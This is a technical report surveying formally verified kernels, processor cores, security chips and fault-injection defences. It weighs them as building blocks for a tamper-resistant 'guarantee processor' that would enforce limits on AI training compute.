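seL4's confidentiality proof does not rule out leaks through cache timing. A cache keeps recently used data close to the processor. Two programs that share no memory can still affect each other's speed through a shared cache, because one program's data can push out the other's. Suppose a malicious rule program can read a developer's model but cannot send anything out, while a second program can send messages. The first could fill the cache to signal a 1 and leave it alone to signal a 0, and the second could read the signal by timing its own memory accesses.

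*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on a proof that seL4 prevents programs from leaking information to each other through timing. The kernel would have to give each program its own part of the cache or erase all traces of the first program before the second one runs. It would also have to wait until a fixed time before starting the second program, since the time needed for erasing might depend on what the first program did. Earlier tests found that x86 and Arm processors lacked instructions to clear much of this state, so software could not close some leaks.

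Sison's group has worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, an open RISC-V design that has the necessary features. One instruction clears the core's internal state and waits until a set time, and the shared cache has adjustable partitions that the kernel can clear one by one. The team is still adding the corresponding proofs to seL4. A new guarantee processor could include the same features, which would be a good reason to design one rather than adapt an existing chip. The proofs would cover leaks between programs, but not an owner who measures the chip's power use from outside.

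### The programs above the kernel

seL4 can prevent a rule program from reading the key, but it cannot make the signing program sign only true statements. Engineers have to prove that separately, and until recently the kernel's proofs gave them less to build on than they might have expected. Programmers rely on the seL4 manual, which describes each request to the kernel in English. Researchers at the University of New South Wales verified the main loop of the Microkit, a toolkit for building systems on seL4, by assuming that these requests work as the manual describes. But Sison points out that nobody had proved that the kernel's specification meets those descriptions.

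The proof is hard for requests that can make a program wait. When a program asks to receive a signal, the kernel may suspend it until another program sends one, and the proof has to allow for anything that happens in between. The gate program on a guarantee processor would spend most of its time waiting for a verdict in this way. Sison reports that the proofs are almost complete for some cases and expects the approach to extend to others.

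LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, comes closer to what a guarantee processor would need. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code. One network driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. Heiser thinks automatic tools can verify components this small, and he expects a comprehensive verification of LionsOS in 2027. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by that year, so a project on their schedule would have to build on unfinished proofs.

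Companies are also building on seL4 for cloud computing. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) describes Atoll, software that runs several customers' virtual machines on one server, with industrial pilots planned for 2026. Atoll's threat model covers attacks between virtual machines, escapes from them, compromised storage and a compromised management system. Atoll is a useful precedent for separating rule programs, but the server's owner is the customers' supplier, not an adversary who might attack it in a laboratory.

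### A smaller verified monitor

Komodo, a research prototype that Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues published in 2017, is a simpler system for isolating programs. It is a small monitor that runs beneath an ordinary operating system on an Arm processor and protects selected programs, called enclaves, from that system and from each other. The researchers proved that the monitor is functionally correct and that it protects the enclaves' integrity and confidentiality. They wrote it in assembly code, so the proof doesn't depend on a C compiler, but it still assumes that the hardware is correct and doesn't cover timing.

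Komodo's monitor stays small partly because the unverified operating system decides when each enclave runs. On a guarantee processor, each rule program could be an enclave, and an attacker who took over the operating system could not read the program's data or change its verdict, but could stop it from running. That would be safe for a rule that must approve a job before the gate opens, because the job could not start without a verdict. For a rule that watches a running job and raises an alarm, it would be safe only if the gate also closed whenever the rule program failed to report on time.

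## Verified processor cores and verified security devices

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor executes each instruction as its manual defines it. If the processor's designers made a mistake, a rule program could read the signing key even though the kernel is correct. Engineers can search for such mistakes in the register-transfer level (RTL) description, which is the source code that design tools turn into a digital circuit's physical layout.

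A guarantee processor could draw on four existing systems. CHERIoT-Ibex is a processor core with a proof that it follows its instruction set specification, and OpenTitan is a complete security chip built around a closely related core. Nvidia has proved some properties of the firmware on its GPUs' security controllers. Researchers at MIT have gone furthest, verifying signing and password devices from a short specification down to the signals on the wires, though these devices are small and do very little.

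### Memory protection inside the processor

CHERIoT-Ibex is Microsoft's open-source extension of Ibex, a 32-bit RISC-V core maintained by the non-profit lowRISC. It could take over some of the work of a kernel like seL4. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address, so a buggy program may calculate the wrong address and use it. CHERIoT replaces pointers with capabilities, each of which holds an address, the range of memory it may access, permissions such as reading or writing, and a tag that programs cannot forge. seL4 uses similar capabilities, but its kernel keeps them in software, whereas CHERIoT's processor checks a capability at every memory access.

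A program can only make a new capability from one it already has, and the new one can never have a wider range or more permissions. This property is called monotonicity. If a rule program starts without a capability for the memory that holds the signing key, and no other program gives it one, it can never reach the key. The processor doesn't need the page tables that seL4 relies on, so it can stay small. But a design error that broke monotonicity would undermine the isolation of every program on the chip.

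*Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) compares the core's RTL with a specification in Sail, a language for defining exactly what each instruction does. The researchers built a prototype compiler that translates Sail into a hardware description language, so that Jasper, a commercial verification tool from Cadence, could analyse the specification and the circuit together. Their main result is that the core's memory reads and writes always match the sequence the specification prescribes, if both start in the same state. They also proved that the core never gets stuck, provided that memory responds within 10 clock cycles and that a sleeping core eventually receives an interrupt.

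These proofs cover runs of any length. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) contrasts them with the more common bounded proofs, which check only a limited number of steps. A bounded proof could miss a bug that appears only after a chip has been running for a while.

### How the tool proves something about every run

Jasper's main method here was *k*-induction. The tool assumes that a property has held for *k* clock cycles in a row and tries to prove that it holds in the next one. But the tool may start from a state the real chip could never reach.

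The earlier counter has the same problem. A tool that assumes only that the total work *T* has not exceeded the limit *L* could consider a state in which *T* already equals *L* but the count *c* is zero. The device would then approve another job and exceed the limit. The real device never reaches that state, but the tool can't rule it out until an engineer adds the statement that *T* = *c*, called an invariant. Ploix and colleagues found almost all of their invariants by hand, studying failed proofs and working out why the tool's counterexample was impossible.

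The core also starts one instruction before finishing the previous one, which complicates verification. When an instruction leaves the execution stage, the verification code calculates what the instruction should do according to the specification and stores the result. It then compares each change the circuit makes with that result. Separate proofs establish that nothing else changes between instructions, so the state at the end of one is the state at the start of the next.

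### What the proof found

The work revealed around 30 bugs, nearly all in the new capability features, and four of them broke monotonicity. One was another case of arithmetic wrapping round. For an access of *w* bytes at address *a*, the core checked whether *a* was less than *t* − *w*, where *t* is the top of the capability's range. With *t* = 0 and *w* = 4, the subtraction wraps round to 4,294,967,292, so almost every address passes. The corrected counter ruled out such wrapping, but here nothing guaranteed that *w* was no larger than *t*, and the fix took several attempts.

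In another bug, the core recognised a certain malformed load instruction as illegal but sent its request to memory anyway. If the reply arrived late, just as another instruction was finishing, the core would merge the two addresses with a bitwise OR.

This was dangerous because, to save space, a CHERIoT capability stores only nine bits for each end of its range, plus a scale, and derives the remaining bits from its address. Suppose a capability covers addresses 256 to 384 and points to 300. If the core merges 300 with a stray 512, the result is 812, and the same stored bits now describe a range from 768 to 896, so the program can access memory it was never given. Instructions that change an address normally check whether the range would change and cancel the capability if so, but the merged address skipped this check.

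Ploix and colleagues point out that the design was still fairly immature and that intensive simulation would have found some of the bugs. They think it unlikely that testing instructions one at a time would have revealed many of the more interesting bugs. They also applied the method to ordinary Ibex and found a memory protection bug that extensive testing had missed. After a program used one particular instruction to remove a permission, the core checked the next instruction against the old permissions. They do not consider this a significant vulnerability.

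### What the proof leaves out

Several of the exclusions matter for a guarantee processor:

- Ploix and colleagues did not attempt complete proofs for the multiplication and division instructions. A guarantee processor would use multiplication to work out that a matrix product takes 2*mkn* operations.
- The proof assumes that nobody puts the core into debug mode and that memory never reports an error. An owner with physical access might try to cause both.
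- It also assumes that every valid capability the core reads from memory is well formed. A faulty DMA device could violate this, as Ploix and colleagues acknowledge, so DMA is as awkward here as it is for seL4.
- The proof covers what the core does but not how long it takes. VeriCHERI, a separate verification project, found that a timing attack on CHERIoT-Ibex could in principle reveal a small amount of information about any word in memory, which might include part of a signing key.

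The specification is a modified version of Microsoft's, so a sceptic would have to review the changes. The last steps from Jasper's results to the main theorem are a written argument that no program has checked. The verification code is public, but a rival government would need a licence for Jasper, a large proprietary program, and would have to trust it. Ploix and colleagues worked to make the proofs run quickly, partly in the hope that non-commercial tools could repeat them. One invariant that covers every capability in the processor takes about two minutes to prove.

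They do not report the total effort, but Ploix did a significant part of the Ibex work as a summer intern at lowRISC, which suggests the project took much less than the 11 person-years spent on seL4. lowRISC quotes Peter Sewell of the University of Cambridge as saying the work shows that full formal verification is viable for such designs "with reasonable effort".

### OpenTitan, a chip in production

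OpenTitan, one of the two designs that Petrie and colleagues recommend extending, puts an Ibex processor core on one chip with the hardware it needs to start securely, store keys and generate random numbers. Engineers call such a chip a root of trust because the rest of the machine's security depends on it.

In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that the first chips, made by Nuvoton, were shipping in Chromebooks. Google expected to deploy them in its data centres later that year. The chips support secure boot with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme that should withstand quantum computers. Petrie and Aarne would like a guarantee processor to have this kind of protection. A second generation is in development and will add other quantum-resistant schemes for secure boot and attestation.

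There is also progress towards a version that could go inside another chip, which is what Petrie and Aarne propose to design. The project timeline published by OpenTitan includes the October 2025 tapeout of Darjeeling, its integrated design, by the chip company Rivos. (A tapeout is the point at which designers send a finished design to the factory.)

Google relies on simulation to support its case for the quality of the whole chip. Engineers run more than 40,000 tests every night, which achieve over 90% code coverage and functional coverage. Code coverage is the share of the design's source code that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of situations they exercise from a list engineers wrote in advance. Neither figure is the probability that the design is correct. In the example of the counter, testing one job that the device approves and another that it blocks would give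 100% code coverage but could still miss the wraparound. Functional coverage would reveal that gap only if somebody had put the wraparound on the list.

The proof for ordinary Ibex is the formal result most relevant to OpenTitan, but it covers a basic configuration of the core and does not fully apply to the production chip. That chip's Ibex has an instruction cache and extra bit-manipulation instructions, and the proof covers neither. Ploix and colleagues mention that another group's formal work found a bug in some of those instructions. Extending the proof to the chip's exact configuration would be an obvious early task for a flexHEG project.

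Verifying the core would still leave the cryptographic circuits, the random number generator, the key storage and the connections between them unverified. The connections matter because even a correct core cannot protect a key that another block on the chip can read. Physical attacks are a separate problem, and Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes a laboratory study, conducted with Google and lowRISC, of the manufactured chip's weaknesses.

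Ownership transfer would need to change. Google presents it as an advantage because it lets the chip's owner control the schedule of firmware updates. A guarantee processor must not give its owner that power, so the developers would have to use something like Petrie and Aarne's *k*-of-*n* rule in place of the code that determines whose signatures the chip accepts. The new code would need its own proof.

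### Nvidia's firmware

Nvidia's on-chip controllers are already inside the accelerators that governments would want to check. On recent GPUs, these include the Foundation Security Processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, it starts from permanent memory inside the GPU and must establish a chain of trust before any other firmware may run.

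Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on Nvidia's controllers appears to be formally verified, citing a case study by AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK. SPARK is a programming language in which developers can state what each piece of code must do and use a tool to prove that it does so. According to AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, Nvidia tried the language in late 2018, and a small team converted nearly all the code of two security applications from C in three months. Nvidia has since used SPARK for the code that authenticates GPU firmware, for start-up firmware, and for parts of a kernel that isolates programs on an embedded system.

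AdaCore describes two kinds of proof. Most of the engineers it quotes emphasise the absence of runtime errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer or letting a sum overflow. Proving this absence would have caught the wraparound in the counter. But it shows only that the code never does anything undefined, not that it does what its designers intended. A secure boot function that accepted every signature could be free of runtime errors.

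The second kind is a proof of functional correctness, like seL4's, which would rule out that function. AdaCore states that Nvidia proves conformance to specifications for its root-of-trust applications. Cameron Buschardt, an Nvidia engineer responsible for an embedded operating system, says he needed this deeper proof for its critical parts. He calls his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms "disastrous", but says he was shocked at how much he could prove after the learning curve. The resulting machine code was almost identical to what he got from C, and he saw no loss of speed.

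Nvidia uses SPARK to verify "selected" firmware components, writes Andrea Bristol of AdaCore, describing a talk by Nvidia's security engineers at the hacker conference DEF CON. Such proofs may therefore not cover all the firmware on a GPU. Choosing small and valuable components is sensible engineering, but a government that relied on the controllers would need to know which components Nvidia had chosen and exactly what it had proved about each.

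James Xu, who manages GPU software security at Nvidia, tells auditors who ask about common programming errors, "You don't need to look at the codebase". This is reasonable for a customer who trusts Nvidia, since the tool has already ruled those errors out. But an auditor from a rival government would need the code and the proof to read the specification, run the prover, and confirm that the verified source code produces the firmware on the device.

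Publishing the SPARK code would solve much of this problem but would reveal nothing about the circuit that runs it. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) describes how hackers set out to attack Nvidia firmware written in SPARK and ended up attacking a vulnerability in the RISC-V instruction set instead. A proof like the one for CHERIoT-Ibex does not automatically protect against this either, because a core that correctly implements a flawed instruction set will have the same flaw.

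### A specification of what a device may reveal

The MIT work concerns hardware security modules, devices that perform a single sensitive task such as signing messages with a secret key. An attacker might learn the key from a wrong answer, an unnecessary error message or how long the device takes to give a correct answer. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) presents Parfait, a framework that covers all three kinds of leak with one definition, called information-preserving refinement.

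Suppose a device stores a four-digit PIN and is specified to answer yes or no to each guess. It compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one. Its answers are always correct, so it would pass an ordinary functional proof. But a wrong guess takes slightly longer to fail if its first digit is correct. An attacker who measures this can find the digits one at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

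Information-preserving refinement compares two worlds. The real world contains the device and a driver, the program that turns a command such as "check 5000" into signals on the wires. An attacker can use the driver or set and read the wires directly on every clock cycle. The ideal world contains only the specification and an emulator, a program that must produce the same signals without access to the PIN. The emulator can send guesses to the specification and see the answers. The device satisfies the definition if there is an emulator for which no attacker can tell the two worlds apart.

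No such emulator exists for the careless PIN checker. If the guess is 5000, the specification returns "no" whether the PIN is 7345 or 5345. The real device stops after one digit in the first case and after two in the second. The emulator receives the same answer both times, so it cannot match the device's delay in both cases.

If the device always compares all four digits in the same amount of time, an emulator is easy to build. It runs a copy of the circuit with a made-up PIN, gets the correct answer from the specification and inserts that answer into the copy. The signals match because the real PIN affects only the answer. The proof does not show that the specification is a good one. This specification allows unlimited guesses, so anyone with enough time can still find the PIN. A limit on guesses would have to be in the specification.

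### From 40 lines to the wires

Knox, an earlier system, proved this property for a whole device in one step. That worked for simple devices but not for public-key signatures, because the gap between the mathematical definition of a signature and the circuit was too large for automatic tools. Parfait splits this gap into smaller ones. If a circuit reveals no more than a program, and the program reveals no more than a specification, then the circuit reveals no more than the specification. Athalye and colleagues proved this rule in the Coq proof assistant.

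| Step | Main tool | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification to program | F\*, a language for writing programs with proofs | A machine-checked proof by the application's developer |
| Program to C | The KaRaMeL compiler | A partial proof on paper |
| C to assembly code | The CompCert compiler | A machine-checked proof of the compiler |
| Assembly code to circuit | Knox2, an extension of Knox | An automatic comparison with the circuit's behaviour on every clock cycle |

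A signature takes tens of millions of clock cycles, so comparing only the final results would produce formulas too complicated to handle. Knox2 instead regularly checks that the assembly code and the circuit agree. When they do, it replaces both formulas with a single new symbol and continues.

Athalye and colleagues used Parfait to verify four devices, including one that hashes passwords and one that signs certificates with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. On an Ibex processor, the signing device has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware code, and its specification is 40 lines long. A sceptic could therefore read a specification about 400 times shorter than the implementation, although it refers to standard definitions of the cryptography, and the driver also needs review. After verifying the device on Ibex, the team needed two more hours of a developer's time to verify the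 same application on another core, PicoRV32.

The 40 lines include a way to avoid repeating the secret number that ECDSA needs for each signature, since a repeat can reveal the key. The device derives each number from a 64-bit counter, and refuses to sign once the counter reaches its maximum instead of letting it wrap round. The devices also keep two copies of their stored data, with a flag that marks the current one. They write new data to the spare copy and then switch the flag in one step, so a power cut can't leave a mixture of old and new data. A guarantee processor could store its count of operations in the same way.

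Checking the circuit matters because cryptographic software usually relies on assumptions about the processor. Athalye and colleagues give the example of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library whose developers assume that multiplication takes the same time for all numbers. On the Arm Cortex-M3 it does not, so carefully written code could still leak a key. Parfait would detect this leak, but it covers only leaks through digital signals. Its threat model excludes power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and physical attacks, all of which the owner of a guarantee processor could use.

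Some of the links between the four steps are arguments on paper. For example, KaRaMeL and CompCert each have their own mathematical definition of C, and Athalye and colleagues assume that both definitions give the program the same result. This assumption is much less to trust than 15,800 lines of unverified code, but it is still part of the trusted computing base.

### How far a signing device is from a guarantee processor

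Parfait's devices all run the same simple loop. They read a command, load the stored data, calculate a response, save the new data and send the response. A guarantee processor would have to receive network traffic, read the accelerator's memory and watch for alarms at the same time.

Rules would also change much more often than a signing device's program does. Parfait's proof covers one program stored permanently in the chip, so new firmware would mean repeating at least part of the proof. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) is a step towards solving this. It verifies a processor against a leakage contract, a list of everything about a program that the processor's timing may reveal. The processor handles interrupts and communicates with other devices. The proof rules out timing leaks for any program that keeps everything on the list independent of its secrets, so nobody has to verify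 the processor again for each new program. Rule programs would still have to be written this way, which is common in cryptography but unusual elsewhere.

A harder problem is deciding what the device may reveal, and to whom. In Parfait, the response time may depend on the command but not on the stored secrets. This is harmless if whoever measures the time also sent the command. But on a guarantee processor, the command might be a developer's declaration of a confidential training run, while a rival watches the network. If checking a model with 200 layers takes twice as long as checking one with 100, the rival learns something about the model from when the certificate appears. The device could hold every reply until a fixed time, or the specification could explicitly permit the leak.

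Speed is the other obstacle. Athalye and colleagues designed Parfait for simple processors and expect high-performance ones to require new techniques. Simple processors are far too slow for the rechecking and encryption that a guarantee processor would have to do.

However, a Parfait-style device could serve as the small verified core suggested earlier, with the helpers outside it. It would need only a few commands, such as one to check and count a job and one to sign a statement that the limit still holds. Its specification might be about as short as the signing device's. Rule programs could run on a separate CHERIoT-Ibex core. This design is probably the most realistic way to use the existing proofs. However, the small device would accept whatever job size it received, so the parties would still have to trust the measurements.

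The table compares the four systems with the main features that Petrie and Aarne want.

| Feature | CHERIoT-Ibex | OpenTitan | Nvidia's controllers | Parfait devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose programs | Yes, with a proof for most instructions | Yes, with a proof for a simpler version of the core | Yes, if Nvidia signs them | No, one permanent program |
| Speed of one Blackwell computing unit | No | No | No | No |
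| Secure boot and updates | Needs other components | Yes, with simulation tests | Yes, with proofs for some of the code | No updates |
| Public-key signatures | Needs software | Yes, with quantum-resistant secure boot | Yes, with SPARK code for authenticating firmware | Yes, with a proof that includes timing, but not quantum-resistant |
| Protection against voltage glitches | Outside the proof | Under laboratory evaluation | Hard for outsiders to assess | Outside the threat model |
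| AES-GCM at 800 gigabits a second | No | No | No public proof | No |
| Access to accelerator memory | Possible, but the proof assumes that DMA devices behave | Needs new hardware | Yes, for at least one controller | No |
| Auditable by a rival state | Yes, but the main tool is proprietary | Yes | No | Yes |

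## Fault injection: the RP2350 challenge and formally checked defences

Every proof described so far applies only to a circuit that behaves as designed. Fault injection can briefly make the circuit behave differently, which may skip an instruction or flip a bit. The owner of a guarantee processor could do this by disturbing the supply voltage (as in the earlier counter example), disturbing the clock, sending an electromagnetic pulse into the chip, or shining a laser on the bare silicon. The proof is still true of the design, but it does not describe the chip during the fault.

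A contest that the British computer maker Raspberry Pi opened in 2024 is good evidence of how hard it is to prepare for this.

### A public test of a one-dollar chip

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small processor with its own memory, that costs about a dollar. It is far simpler than a guarantee processor, but both must run only firmware signed with the right key and protect a stored secret from anyone with physical access to the chip.

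Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the contest and its results. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the permanent memory of a locked chip. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so the company doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. Four entries then succeeded, and each won the full prize. Hextree, a security team that Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth weakness.

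The designers had expected such attacks. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the chip's main defences, which include glitch detectors and start-up code hardened against faults. A separate coprocessor adds random delays, checks that the program's steps run in the right order and validates important values.

| Found by | Means | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
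| Aedan Cullen | Interrupted power to the permanent memory | A power fault would corrupt a known test value that the chip reads along with its security settings |
| Marius Muench | Voltage glitch | Earlier code had already checked which kind of restart the user requested |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser | The firmware that the chip checks is the firmware that it runs |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses | An attacker could not reliably place two faults without setting off the detectors |
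| IOActive, a security company | Ion beam inspection, with no fault | Nobody could read the permanent memory by examining it |

A proof of functional correctness would probably not have stopped any of these attacks, because none of them depended on errors in the chip's normal operation. Muench's attack shows a particular difficulty for proofs. The code that received the restart command was hardened against faults, but the code that carried it out relied on the request having already been checked. Proofs divide work in the same way, with one function establishing a condition and the next assuming it. A fault between the two can make the condition false even though both functions are correct.

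The earlier specification for firmware updates requires the device to install exactly the bytes it hashed, and Courdesses' attack breaks this property. His fault made the chip hash different data with a valid signature and then run the unsigned firmware. In Cullen's attack, the memory kept returning the last value it had read, which was the test value. The test therefore passed, and the test value replaced the real security settings.

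The glitch detectors also depended on assumptions. Muench and colleagues found that the designers had calibrated them for the chip's normal clock speed, but one of the attacked programs ran on a slower clock. The detectors measure at particular places on the chip, so they can miss an electromagnetic pulse that affects a small area elsewhere. Hextree reported that even at the highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults reliably, and how much a laser attack costs.

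### What the maker could repair

In *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, Raspberry Pi announced a revised chip that fixes four of the five weaknesses. Its engineers changed some of the chip's wiring layers, which also hold the start-up code. The company stopped making the original version and withdrew its unsold stock.

The revision could not fix chips that customers already had. Customers could avoid two of the weaknesses by switching off a vulnerable feature, but they had no such remedy for Cullen's and Courdesses' attacks. A guarantee processor would have the same problem, since a firmware update cannot repair the permanent code that runs before the firmware. The processor's owner might also want to keep the weakness. If someone found such a flaw after an agreement took effect, the parties might have to replace the hardware or inspect it more often.

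The revised chip is still vulnerable to IOActive's attack, but storing secrets differently can make the attack less useful. The attack reveals only whether at least one of two neighbouring bits is a 1. If the device stores each secret bit as either 01 or 10, every pair contains a 1, so the attacker learns nothing. IOActive might be able to separate the two bits with more work, so Raspberry Pi also recommends spreading each secret over a larger block of data and recovering it by hashing.

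Entrants in Raspberry Pi's second contest had to find a way to extract an encryption key through side channels. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) reports that nobody had won after almost six months, so the company made the task easier by removing one of the defences. The lack of a winner is mildly encouraging, but the first contest also passed its original deadline without one.

### Redundancy buys time

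Chip designers have four common defences against faults:

- Software or hardware can repeat an important check. OpenTitan checks the token that unlocks its most sensitive debugging state three times.
- Two processor cores can run the same program in lockstep while a circuit compares their outputs. OpenTitan's second core runs slightly behind the first, which makes it harder to cause the same error in both. According to *SCRAMBLE-CFI* (2023), this more than doubles the processor's area.
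- An error-detecting code adds extra bits to a value so that a small change makes it invalid. OpenTitan uses such codes in its memory, its registers and the connections between them.
- A glitch sensor looks for disturbances, usually in the supply voltage, and stops the chip or raises an alarm.

The first three are forms of redundancy, which forces the attacker to cause several faults instead of one. Suppose one fault succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and the attacker can make ten tries a second. The expected wait is 100 seconds. If the attack needs two independent faults, it succeeds once in a million tries, and the expected wait is about 28 hours. With three faults, it is a little over three years.

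An owner who will have the chip for years can wait twenty-eight hours. The faults may also not be independent. Hextree could trigger its double fault fairly reliably, and once an owner has adjusted the equipment to cause the first fault, the second may be much easier. If the second fault worked one time in ten after the first succeeded, the expected wait would fall to about 17 minutes.

Redundancy helps much more if the device limits the number of attempts. OpenTitan allows 24 attempts to change its life-cycle state, which determines whether features such as debugging are available. With the same odds, 24 attempts give a 2.4% chance of success when one fault is enough, but only 0.0024% when two are needed. A detector that only halts the chip doesn't limit attempts, because the owner can restart it and try again. A guarantee processor would have to record each alarm in permanent memory, then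 erase its keys after too many alarms or at least keep the record for an inspector.

Honest owners' chips will raise some alarms too. Meta's Llama 3 training run had about one interruption per accelerator every five years. If false alarms were that rare, a lifetime limit of 24 would almost never disable an honest owner's chip. A faulty power supply could still set off alarms throughout a data centre at once, so inspectors might need some way to restore disabled devices.

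### A theorem that allows for faults

Testing the physical chip can find weaknesses but cannot cover every fault. *InjectV* (2026), which presents a fault simulator for RISC-V processors, calls exhaustive search on physical devices intractable because there are too many combinations of timing, location and chip state.

Formal verification can cover all the faults in a precisely defined class by proving that no attack with at most *k* faults of type *T* succeeds. The type specifies where and when a fault can occur and what it does, such as flipping a bit or forcing it to zero. The engineer also has to define a successful attack, for example as one that opens the accelerator's gate without approval and without triggering an alarm.

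A common method models two copies of the circuit with the same inputs and allows faults in only one. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then searches for a case in which the faulty copy gives a wrong output without raising an alarm. Any case it finds is a possible attack for the engineer to examine. If it proves that no such case exists, the theorem holds for that model.

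Suppose a guarantee processor represents "open the gate" as 011 and "keep it closed" as 100, and treats every other pattern as an error. Changing 100 to 011 requires flipping all three bits. If *T* covers only single-bit flips on the three wires, the theorem is true for *k* = 2 and false for *k* = 3. But if a single logic gate earlier in the circuit controls all three wires, one fault there can flip them together. If *T* also covers faults in that logic gate, the theorem is false even for *k* = 1.

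The choice of *T* can therefore matter more than the size of *k*. *µARCHIFI* (Tollec, Asavoae and colleagues, 2023) modelled programs and processors together. In one test, a program compared two PINs on Secure Ibex, the lockstep version of the core in OpenTitan. The attacker could cause up to five faults, but only in the second core, which checks the first. The attacker could not log in with the wrong PIN, since the first core was unaffected and would still have rejected it.

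Another test used an unprotected core and the version of the PIN program with the most software defences. A single fault in the core's control registers was enough to bypass them. Three solvers each found the attack in about two to five minutes.

### Weak points in OpenTitan's circuits

In *SYNFI*, Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022) examined parts of OpenTitan before manufacture. They worked on the netlist, the list of logic gates and connections that design tools produce from the RTL. They measured circuit area in gate equivalents. One gate equivalent is the area of a simple two-input gate with about four transistors.

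A single fault in the AES encryption block, which then had no protection against faults, could change the counter that tracks encryption rounds or release unfinished results to software. Nasahl and colleagues added redundant counters and ran three copies of the control logic, one with inverted outputs. They then searched part of the design, about 356 gate equivalents in size, for faults that would release a result too early.

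| Simultaneous faults | Combinations tested | Successful attacks | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | None | Under 5 minutes |
| 2 | 170,982 | None | 1 hour |
| 3 | About 35 million | 0.02% | 38 hours, on a larger computer |

These guarantees apply to the circuit states the engineer specifies. The engineer can test every state of a small counter, but for larger circuits Nasahl and colleagues recommend focusing on the most sensitive states.

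They also tested OpenTitan's standard protected counter, which is relevant because a guarantee processor's compute limit depends on a count. One version of the counter keeps one number that counts up and another that counts down, and raises an alarm if their sum changes. With a limit of 250, a count of 200 would have 50 beside it. A fault that turned 200 into 72 would change the sum to 122 and set off the alarm. But both numbers advance on the same signal. If a fault suppresses that signal, they stay at 200 and 50, so the sum is still right even though the device has not counted the job. The counter's documentation already mentioned this weakness. A guarantee processor should therefore generate the signal for each number separately.

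Design tools can also remove a defence. One of OpenTitan's signals used the four-bit codes 1001 and 0110, so that an attacker would have to flip four bits. Because the first and last bits are always equal, and so are the middle two, the tool merged each pair to save space, which left only two bits to flip. The simplified circuit behaves identically in the absence of faults, so an ordinary proof that the netlist matches the RTL would still succeed. Nasahl and colleagues restored the protection by configuring the tool not to change those registers.

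Nasahl and colleagues got better results for OpenTitan's life-cycle controller, which can give the manufacturer access to debugging features if a chip comes back for repair. They found no single fault that could defeat any of the three token checks, and jumping directly to the debugging state required at least seven bit flips. Results like these could help justify the CHERIoT-Ibex proof's assumption that nobody puts the core into debug mode.

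The circuit area that redundancy adds depends on what it protects. The AES control logic grew from 211 to 909 gate equivalents with all its defences added, which is still only about 3,600 transistors. Ansari doubted that the embedded off-switch, with its limit of 40,000 transistors per block, had room for physical defences. A small counter and gate protected this way would probably fit within that limit, but a Secure Ibex, which has more than 500,000 transistors, would not.

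### Proving the whole core safe from one fault

Specialised tools can check the fault resistance of fairly large encryption circuits. *SAT-based Formal Fault-Resistance Verification of Cryptographic Circuits* (2023) tested one on circuits with up to 40,184 gates. Processors are harder to verify because a fault can stay in a register for an unknown time before it affects anything, so a bounded proof might miss the effect.

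Tollec, Hadžić and colleagues solved this with induction in *Fault-Resistant Partitioning of Secure CPUs for System Co-Verification against Faults* (2024). They divide the processor's registers into groups, such as one for each of the two lockstep cores. For a single fault, they prove that if at most one group contains errors in one clock cycle, at most one does in the next, unless an alarm is triggered. They also prove that errors in one group cannot change the processor's outputs without triggering an alarm. Together, these two proofs cover every program and runs of any length.

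They applied the method to a development version of Secure Ibex with about 130,000 gate equivalents and considered a temporary bit flip at any of 125,080 locations. The lockstep mechanism alone took about 25 hours, and the final proof then took almost 42 hours. The final proof did not cover the instruction cache or the sleep mode.

The analysis found two weaknesses in the design. The lockstep cores share one set of registers, and at 172 locations a single fault could make the circuit read the wrong register. Both cores would then receive the same wrong value and produce matching outputs, so the comparison would not detect the error. Tollec and colleagues added checks to the circuit that selects a register and proved that the new version detects any single fault. The repaired circuit was slightly smaller than the original.

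The other weakness was a one-bit register that switches off the comparison while the cores start up. If it became zero later, the comparison would stop. The proof assumes the register starts at one, although faults can still affect it afterwards. OpenTitan adopted improvements for both weaknesses.

Before the repair, Tollec and colleagues simulated the register fault while OpenTitan ran different programs. The signature check in its secure boot, which took 2,526 instructions, withstood all 122,048 faults they tried, although 26,810 of those runs ended in a timeout. In all eight versions of the PIN program, some faults let the attacker interfere with the limit on guesses, for example by disturbing the step that reduces the number remaining. A rule program that deducts work from a compute allowance performs a similar step, so it would need either the repaired core or its own protection.

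The alarm may lag a wrong output by up to two clock cycles. That is too late if the output has already opened a gate or released part of a key. A guarantee processor should hold back any such output until those two cycles have passed without an alarm.

Tollec and colleagues have published their code, which uses open-source tools, so a rival government could repeat the work without a Jasper licence. The government would have to use the final netlist, because the factory's design tools might produce a different circuit from the one studied.

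### Attacks that the theorem leaves out

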